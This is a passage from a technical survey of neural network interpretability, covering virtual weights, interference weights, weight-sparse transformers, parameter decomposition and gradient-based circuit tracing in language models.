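Interesting connections often link neurons that are not in adjacent layers. For these pairs, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights along each route from one neuron to the other, add up the products, and call the sum the expanded weight. In practice, they compute it by replacing each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one and calculating a gradient.

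Expanded weights are especially useful in InceptionV1, which often squeezes a layer into a much smaller one before a large convolution to save computing time. Neurons in these bottlenecks are often polysemantic, so it is easier to skip them and connect the wider layers on either side. The curve detector grids are expanded weights across a bottleneck, calculated by ignoring one ReLU.

Ignoring the nonlinearity can hide a connection completely. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right of a patch of image, and suppose that two intermediate units feed a boundary detector $y$:

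$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_L - x_R), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_R - x_L), \qquad y = A + B$$

The expanded weight from $x_L$ to $y$ is 1 through $A$ and −1 through $B$, a total of 0. The expanded weight from $x_R$ is also 0. Yet when only the left side has detail, so that $x_L = 1$ and $x_R = 0$, $y = 1$. The expanded weights cancel because they add up both routes, but the two routes are never active at the same time. Voss and colleagues found this problem in InceptionV1's real boundary detectors. They suggest calculating the gradient for a particular image instead, or looking for the largest gradient that any image can produce.

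### Virtual weights in a transformer

The formula for a virtual weight follows from the residual stream being a sum. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $o_i$ its output vector. Its whole layer adds $\sum_i a_i o_i$. Later layers only add to the stream, so this sum is still in it when it reaches neuron $j$ in a later layer. If $w_j$ is that neuron's input vector and $r_{\text{other}}$ is everything else in the stream, then, leaving normalisation aside, neuron $j$ receives

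$$w_j \cdot \Big(\sum_i a_i\, o_i + r_{\text{other}}\Big) = \sum_i a_i\,(w_j\cdot o_i) + w_j\cdot r_{\text{other}}$$

Neuron $i$ therefore contributes $a_i V_{ji}$, where $V_{ji} = w_j\cdot o_i$ is the virtual weight. No nonlinearity acts on this direct route, so the virtual weight avoids the error of expanded weights. However, it omits every route through neurons in the layers between. One of those neurons might add the opposite of $o_i$ to the stream, which would cancel most of neuron $i$'s contribution before it reaches neuron $j$.

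In a gated MLP, where a neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, every earlier neuron has two virtual weights to it, one for the gate reading $g$ and one for the value reading $u$. Take a stream with three dimensions and an earlier neuron with the output vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the later neuron's gate input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and its value input is (1, 0, −0.75), the virtual weights are

$$0.6\times0.5 + 0\times0.5 + 0.8\times0.5 = 0.70, \qquad 0.6\times1 + 0\times0 - 0.8\times0.75 = 0$$

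The earlier neuron drives the gate but has no direct effect on the value. An analyst who checked only the value input would conclude that the two neurons were unconnected.

Whether the 0.70 weight excites or inhibits the later neuron also depends on the value reading, which other units influence. Suppose that the earlier neuron's activation is 2, the rest of the stream gives a gate reading of 1, and $\sigma$ is ReLU. The earlier neuron then raises the gate reading from 1 to 2.4. If the value reading is 3, the later neuron's activation rises from 3 to 7.2. If it is −3, the activation falls from −3 to −7.2, and if it is 0, the activation doesn't change. The effect of a virtual weight to the value input has a more stable sign, because the usual choices of $\sigma$ never go far below zero.

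### Normalisation and attention heads

Most transformers normalise the stream before each layer. They divide it by its overall size at that token, then multiply each coordinate by a number fixed in training. An analyst can include the fixed numbers in the input vector, but the division depends on the input. If the stream is twice as large at one token as at another, the same connection has half the effect there. The effective size of a virtual weight therefore varies between tokens, although the order of a neuron's inputs at any one token stays the same because the division affects them all equally. The stream also tends to grow as layers add to it, so an early neuron's contribution shrinks relative to the total.

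Attention heads create further routes. A head can copy part of neuron $i$'s output from token $t$ to a later token $q$, where neuron $j$ reads it. Again leaving normalisation aside, this contributes

$$a_i\, A_{qt}\,\big(w_j\cdot W_O W_V\, o_i\big)$$

The part in brackets is a virtual weight through that head, and it is fixed, like the direct one. But the attention share $A_{qt}$ changes with every text, so the weights alone cannot determine the strength of the connection. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, so a neuron in layer 10 can reach one in layer 20 by 320 routes through one head and about 46,000 routes through two. Neuron $i$ can also influence where a head attends, and none of these virtual weights includes that effect.

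### When a large weight does nothing

A virtual weight has no effect while the sending neuron is inactive, and it may have none even when that neuron is active, if the receiving neuron is too far below its threshold for the extra input to matter. A neuron that responds to French recipes and one that responds to Python code could have a large virtual weight between them that never affects the model's output. Strong negative weights are an exception, because they may be why the two neurons are never active together.

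Such connections arise because a model has many more neurons than its stream has dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space can contain only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but, as Olah and colleagues note in their essay, it can contain exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly every pair of these directions overlaps slightly.

The overlap is easy to estimate for random directions. Two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions have a dot product that averages zero and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt d$. Llama 3.1 8B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so this is 1/64. If 5% of the 14,336 neurons in an earlier layer are active, that makes 717 neurons. If each has an activation of 1, their random contributions add up to noise of about

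$$\frac{\sqrt{717}}{64} \approx 0.42$$

A perfectly aligned connection from one neuron with an activation of 1 contributes 1. This contribution stands out from one layer's noise, but ten such layers would produce noise of about 1.3.

Weak connections are hard to identify when the weights are read one at a time, because chance overlaps can be just as large. Among 14,336 random virtual weights, the largest would be only about 0.06, so a weight of 1 clearly stands out. But around 20 would exceed 0.05 by chance, so a real connection of that size would be hard to distinguish from them. These figures only indicate the scale of the problem, because trained neurons don't point in random directions and training reduces overlaps that do serious harm.

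### Interference weights

If the features in two layers are in superposition, the weights between them must be too. Some of the resulting connections are useful to the network, while others, called interference weights, exist only because the feature directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference weights in a network small enough for the correct answer to be known, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

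The network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights would be real and the other 9,900 would be zero. In the trained network, the real weights were clearly positive, but many of the others were interference weights, which were not zero. Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from different random starting values. Its real weights were also positive, but its interference weights were unrelated to those in the first network.

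In this network, one could remove the interference weights by discarding the small ones. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and real connections of many strengths. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers had seen a similar overlap in an actual language model.

An interference weight can be defined in two main ways. The first defines it as the difference between a weight and the value it would have in an ideal network with enough room for every feature. The second counts a weight as interference if ablating it leaves the model's loss, or error, unchanged or lowers it. Both definitions require work on every pair of features, which is impractical when a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion pairs.

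Olah and colleagues therefore tested scores that are easier to compute, including the weight's size, how often it acts and its average contribution. These looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they preserved than by how many real weights they identified. The first standard is reasonable because missing a weak connection sacrifices less of that benefit than missing a strong one. But the note is informal, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

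### Connection maps between learned features

Anthropic's researchers had already tried to build input-independent maps for larger models in early 2025, using transcoder features as the units, but they immediately ran into interference. In an 18-layer model, many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the model's largest positive virtual weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

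They filtered the map by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. For a source feature $i$ and a target feature $j$, the score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\;V_{ji}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. If two features have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together, their score is 0. If another pair has a virtual weight of only 0.5, but the source has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, the score is 1. Sorting by this score removed many of the unrelated connections of the game-name feature and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee.

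The score has two weaknesses. It ranks some tiny virtual weights highly only because the features they connect are often active together. In Sporns's terms, the map then partly shows functional connectivity, although it was meant to show wiring. The score also misses inhibition. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the score discards the connection.

A second approach is to restrict the map to features active on one kind of task. For addition problems, the researchers kept 2,931 features of the 18-layer model, and most connections between them made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Some other parts of the map were also readable. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, general features for harmful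 requests received input from features for many specific kinds of harm. Most connections outside such areas remained hard to understand, partly because the maps left out the routes through attention heads.

### Measuring interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) showed that particular weights in a trained transformer were interference, which the work above had not done. They trained a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters, leaving out normalisation so that the virtual weights would be exact. They replaced its MLP neurons with transcoder features and calculated all 331 million virtual weights between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens, including those through attention heads. The model has over 100 times as many virtual weights as parameters.

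They gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when it is ablated, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to an output token, they estimate effectiveness as

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\big]$$

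where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token. Suppose that two weights have the same source, with $s = 1$. A weight of 4 to a token whose probability is always 0.0001 scores 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to a token at 0.5 scores 0.125. The second weight is a quarter of the size but about 150 times as effective, because the first one promotes a token that other connections have already ruled out.

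The clearest case is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight can therefore only make predictions worse, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, and the other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters. The example is convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly chosen transcoder feature can't explain the result.

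Large weights are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the pieces the model uses to assemble Chinese characters, and these weights were very helpful. However, the largest weights of a feature that responds to the ends of French words were to Arabic script, and they were ineffective or harmful.

Another feature is active on line breaks in computer code. Attention supplies the evidence that the text is code, and negative weights from spaces and similar tokens prevent the feature from becoming active on anything except a line break. The feature's largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but these have almost no effect because the positional input through the attention heads cancels most of the direct positional input. A reader who looked only for strong excitation would therefore misunderstand the feature.

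Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight of each type was at least ten times as effective as every harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, so the score can find important connections but cannot remove all the interference.

Turner and colleagues then deleted the least effective weights and measured the loss. Training had reduced the loss from 8.32, the value for random guessing, to 3.38.

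| Virtual weights deleted | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Deleting the smallest virtual weights instead did far more damage. But even after 85% of the virtual weights are deleted, about 50 million remain, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Better scoring would not help much, because nearly half of the virtual weights in a larger sample had positive average helpfulness. A less strict standard, keeping only enough weights to account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, would require about 2.4% of them. That is still some 8 million connections, and removing many weights at once could have effects that single ablations do not predict.

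Turner and colleagues conclude that the choice of units is a bigger obstacle than interference. If the model works with languages or parts of speech, a single rule such as "a token that ends a word leads to one that begins a word" appears as thousands of separate connections between tokens, whereas units that matched the rule would need only one. Some of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic, which added more connections. Another solution is to train a model with few weights from the start.

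It is also uncertain whether interference weights are safe to ignore. All these scores depend on the text used to calculate them, and two features that never occur together in that text could still occur together in an unusual prompt. The weight between them would then act like any other. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think real weights probably matter more for alignment, but they are not fully convinced. A map without interference weights is therefore better for explaining what a model learned to do than for predicting everything it might do.

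## Making connections few enough to read

The one-layer model in the last section still had about 50 million virtual weights after Turner and colleagues deleted 85% of them. Researchers have tried two ways to get a shorter list. One is to train a network in which most weights are zero, so it has few connections. The other is to rewrite a trained network's weights as a combination of simpler pieces.

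### Training a network with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. Weights set to zero still received updates, so they could become nonzero again if they became useful. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

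Each neuron in a weight-sparse model reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels. Training discourages spreading one concept over many channels because that would use up scarce nonzero weights. The channels also become usable units of analysis, unlike the coordinates of an ordinary residual stream, because rotating a weight-sparse model's residual stream would make most of its zero weights nonzero.

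To extract circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and reads from or writes to single residual channels. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. A pruning algorithm gives every node an on-off switch, mean-ablates the nodes that are off, and adjusts the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

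At any given loss, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code about equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

### Two circuits step by step

One of the tasks is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

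1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on either kind of opening quote. Another has a positive activation on a double quote and a negative one on a single quote.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend and the second neuron's signal as the content to copy. At the end of the string, it therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

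The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that, with so few edges, someone could have found the mechanism by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. A channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all preceding tokens. A later head promotes the double bracket if the average exceeds a threshold.

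This account predicts that the model will close long nested lists with too few brackets, because the average falls as the list gets longer. If each opening bracket contributes 1, a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.1, the same as a flat list with one in 10 tokens. A nested list with two in 200 tokens averages only 0.01. The model did make this mistake, even without any pruning. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list also caused errors in the expected direction. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

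Most of the network is less tidy. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of the simplified circuit have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. Explaining each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day, and they chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

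### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained similar models on short stories and largely reproduced the finding that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits. The sparse models did better than the dense one on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of them did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then used the pruning algorithm to search for a circuit that should not exist, one that completes phrases such as "when Leo ran," with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The algorithm can evidently build a new mechanism from parts of the model by removing other parts.

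In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The training examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used only the shortcut and got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

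Normalisation partly explains how such small circuits can succeed. Removing most nodes reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what is left, including contributions that would have been weak in the full model. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes.

These experiments mostly set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had around 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The results are evidence against the pruning algorithm rather than against training with few weights. The bracket circuit is still better supported than a circuit known only by its size and score, because it correctly predicted a mistake that the unpruned model makes.

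### The cost of sparse training, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference arises because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip is about 16 times faster at multiplying these blocks than at other arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

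Sparsity also reduces capability. With the total number of weights fixed, keeping fewer of them nonzero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because there are more places to put those weights. But Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their survey. In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers describes weight sparsity as a simple way to rule out interference weights, but at "a terrible cost".

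To get around this drawback, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an existing dense one. They connect the two with bridges, small trained maps between the models' activity before each attention and MLP layer. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and the other half converts it back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and rewards them for matching the dense model's output.

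A bridge can also convert an intervention on the sparse model into one on the dense model. In a pair of four-layer models, Gao and colleagues found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of an opening quote. They calculated how the channel would change if a double quote became a single one, converted this change with the bridge and added it to the dense model's activity. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

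This shows that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that influences the right behaviour. But the dense model may compute the quote type from other connections, since different circuits can produce the same activity. The hybrids used in training also switch between models only once. Two four-layer models, each with eight attention and MLP layers, can be mixed in 256 ways, and the bridges may fail in mixtures that training did not cover.

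A network can also have few active units instead of few weights. The *Sparse Transformer*, a five-layer model trained on children's stories, lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss. Circuits for 14 of 15 further predictions reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. Each neuron still has a full set of input and output weights, so this approach reduces the number of units active on one input but not the number of connections.

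### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

They set one MLP weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and recorded how much its prediction changed at each token. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

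To score a rule, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the rule held, and then everywhere except where it did not hold. Let $L_0$ be the original model's loss and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight ablated everywhere. Let $L_f$ be the loss when the weight works only where the rule holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it works only where the rule fails. Their scores are equivalent to

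$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_{\neg f}}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose that ablating a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring the weight where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.0008, the inverse is 0.2.

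The overall score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse. Here it is 0.8, and a rule needs at least 0.75 to pass. A rule that is always true would score 1 without explaining anything, so no rule is allowed to hold for more than half of all tokens. A rule that picks half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to Gao and colleagues' sparse model, to a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained with the same architecture, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. They scored each rule on the text used to write it, on one sample of new text, and on ten more new samples. To pass the last and strictest test, a rule needed an average score that was high enough and reliably above chance.

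| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples (robust rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights tested. The range of 12 to 31% for sparse models in the paper's abstract matches none of these columns. It lies between the robust rates of 9.6 to 15.0% and the rates of 17.2 to 35.3% on a single new sample. The robust rates are safer to use, because a rule can pass on one sample by luck. Luck mattered most for Pythia-70m, where about half of the variation in scores between weights disappeared when the text changed, compared with 10 to 15% in the sparse models.

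Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity, but clearer roles for individual weights explain only part of the gap. A dense model also spreads its computation across many more weights, so removing one usually has too small an effect to measure reliably. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the robust test.

About 85 to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. They may still have a describable role, because the rules could test only nearby tokens. A weight that responds to references to people, or to a bracket opened 50 tokens earlier, could fail for lack of a suitable rule. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule limited to the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also examine the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Pass rates varied by up to about 30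 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

Other weights probably fail because they do so little that their scores are mostly noise, or because they have several unrelated roles. A weight with a backup elsewhere in the network will also seem unimportant when ablated alone. The test does not distinguish these cases, so a weight that fails remains unexplained and may still be useful. Passing the test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

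Where rules did pass, they revealed details that a neuron's activity doesn't show. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model, which seemed simply to detect numbers, had nine input weights, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model was active on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its 86 input weights responded to such verbs, while negative ones responded to verbs such as "thought" and "believed" and kept the neuron inactive on them. Someone who labelled the neuron by the text that activates it would miss this inhibition.

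Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if you count the weights that are zero. This is true but not very informative, because a zero weight doesn't need an explanation.

### Decomposing the weights of a finished model

Single weights in dense models almost never passed the test, but groups of weights might still have clear roles. Parameter decomposition is a way to find such groups by writing a model's weights as a sum of components. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), optimised the components at once to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be needed in as small a number as possible on any one input.

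APD could find the known mechanisms of toy models, but it took too much computing power and depended heavily on its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more stable version that needs less computing power. This version recovered the known mechanisms of slightly larger toy models more accurately.

A component that covers every weight matrix takes up as much memory as the model itself. The stochastic version therefore divides each matrix $W$ separately into rank-one pieces:

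$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the activity along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$, much as a neuron does. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can represent features in superposition. A small trained network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training weakens the unimportant pieces at random, penalises any change in the model's output, and pushes the importance estimates as low as possible.

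Weakening pieces at random rarely tests the combination that would damage the output most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for that combination and called the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. If two pieces cancel each other, a method that only removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could discard both. VPD would also test removing just one of them, which changes the output, so it would count both as important.

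Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into embeddings and the final stream into scores. They provided 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The pieces tended to matter on coherent kinds of text. In attention layers, many had specific roles spread over several heads, which analysts would miss if they treated each head as a unit. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

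The researchers measured how much of the model the pieces captured by comparing each version's loss with the original model's loss at earlier stages of its training.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

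All the pieces together come close to the original model, but the few rated important at each token do much worse on their own, so some of what the model does depends on pieces rated unimportant. The search for harmful combinations confirms this. After 20 steps of searching, the output's divergence from the original's was a moderate 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would be undesirable, but the list of about 205 pieces clearly does not fully explain each prediction.

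They also compared VPD with transcoders as replacements for the MLP layers. VPD needed fewer active parts for the same loss when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared with matched objectives, although VPD's results depended less on the training objective than the transcoders' did. Some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when their reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, as neurons in gated MLPs can.

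### Sparse weight decomposition

The pieces of a parameter decomposition are few on any one input, but each can connect to every coordinate of the layers it joins. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, limited the connections instead. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that contain mostly zeros. If $h$ is the activity entering the matrix, written as a row, the method looks for

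$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

The average is over activity recorded on sample text. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. A unit that reads from 10 coordinates and writes to 10 replaces 100 weights with 20 connections. The method comes from research on compressing models, and it doesn't require a separate network that imitates the original.

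Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix at a time, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, a close approximation needed only a few thousand tokens of sample text, while transcoders and versions of VPD needed about a million. They then extracted circuits for tasks such as choosing a later year or the right pronoun. For the same effect on behaviour, their circuits had fewer connections than those from a transcoder or a modified VPD whose overall loss was almost identical.

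Comparing the number of connections favours their method by design, because it is the only one that limits connections directly. Its circuits also usually had fewer units, which is a more neutral advantage. The 27-billion-parameter model is far larger than the 67-million-parameter model used for VPD, but replacing one matrix leaves nearly all of the larger model unchanged.

GPT-2 small was the only model in which Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices. The small errors in each matrix accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries on ordinary text, without adding any connections, reduced the loss to 3.44. They also used Gao and colleagues' method to train a model of the same size with the same number of nonzero weights. It reached a loss of 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text.

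The retraining makes this a less certain guide to the original GPT-2 because it rewarded correct next-token predictions, not agreement with the original model. The retrained connections could therefore produce similar predictions in a different way. The replacement also has 26.77 million nonzero weights, about a third of the number in the matrices it replaced, whereas Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000.

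Individual units can still have clear effects. In one attention head, removing a single unit that helps determine where the head attends redirected most of its attention to the first token. But the units are not independent, because the joint effect of those that feed an MLP's nonlinearity often differed from the sum of their separate effects.

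## Tracing the connections that act on a given input

Sparse training and weight decomposition cut down a model's connections for all inputs at once. Explaining one output, or one kind of output, is easier because most connections do nothing on any particular input. Attention shares are also known once the model has processed a text, and they determine the strengths of routes through attention heads, which virtual weights alone do not.

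### The procedure

Most tracing follows six steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a score for it. For subject-verb agreement, the score can be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.
2. Choose a comparison input that differs only in the relevant respect, such as "The parent" for "The parents", or use a baseline in which every unit's activation is zero.
3. Score every unit by how much it contributes to the behaviour, and keep the units with the highest scores.
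4. Score the connections among the units that remain.
5. Prune the weakest connections, along with any unit left without inputs or outputs.
6. Describe what the remaining units respond to, then change their activations to test the description.

The comparison in the second step determines what the trace can find. Suppose a unit signals that a verb should come next. Choosing "are" depends on this unit, but it is equally active after "The parent" and "The parents", so a trace that compares the two gives it a score of zero. Comparing the unit's activation with zero instead gives it a nonzero score. A zero baseline also works on ordinary text, where no matching pair exists, but it includes units that are active on almost everything. In their case studies, Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions.

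### Exact scores and their cost

To measure a unit's contribution exactly, the analyst runs the model on the original input $x$, replaces the activation of unit $v$ with its value on the comparison input $x'$, and lets the rest of the model continue. The contribution is the resulting fall in the score $m$:

$$c(v) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid v \leftarrow v(x')\big)$$

Activation patching is a form of ablation in which the fixed value comes from another input, $x'$. Path patching is the equivalent for connections. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that it changes one path and leaves the rest of the network untouched. To test the connection from unit $s$ to unit $t$, the analyst gives $t$ the contribution that $s$ would have made on $x'$, while every other unit still receives the original contribution from $s$. The change in $t$ spreads to the output, and the analyst records the new score.

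Scoring each connection takes a separate run of the model. A thousand units have up to about 500,000 connections between them, so scoring them all could take 500,000 runs for one sentence and 150 million for an average over 300 sentences. Those thousand units have to be found first, and at a single token Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of MLP neurons in different layers.

Gradients make the problem manageable. The gradient of the score with respect to a unit is the rate at which the score changes as the unit's activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives this rate for every unit in the model. Multiplying it by the difference in the unit's activation between the two inputs estimates the exact score:

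$$\hat c(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$$

For a connection, let $z_s$ be the vector that unit $s$ adds to the residual stream and $\nabla_t m$ the gradient of the score with respect to the input of unit $t$. The estimate is then

$$\hat c(s \to t) = \big(z_s(x) - z_s(x')\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_t m$$

Two forward passes, one for each input, give all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this replaces one forward pass per connection with a small constant number of passes.

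The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two inputs, which is often false. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact scores for connections. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact scores and were about twice as large as the real effects. For the biggest outlier, the score changed quickly at first as the connection moved towards its comparison value and then levelled off, so the initial rate of change exaggerated the full effect. The paper still found the method useful for discovering circuits, which requires ranking the connections well rather than estimating the size of their effects accurately.

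### Integrated gradients

A flat region causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the score rises one for one with a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. If the activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the comparison, the unit's exact contribution is 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the single-gradient estimate as unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero, however much the activation matters.

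Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over $n$ points between the comparison value and the original one:

$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{\,v \,=\, v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}$$

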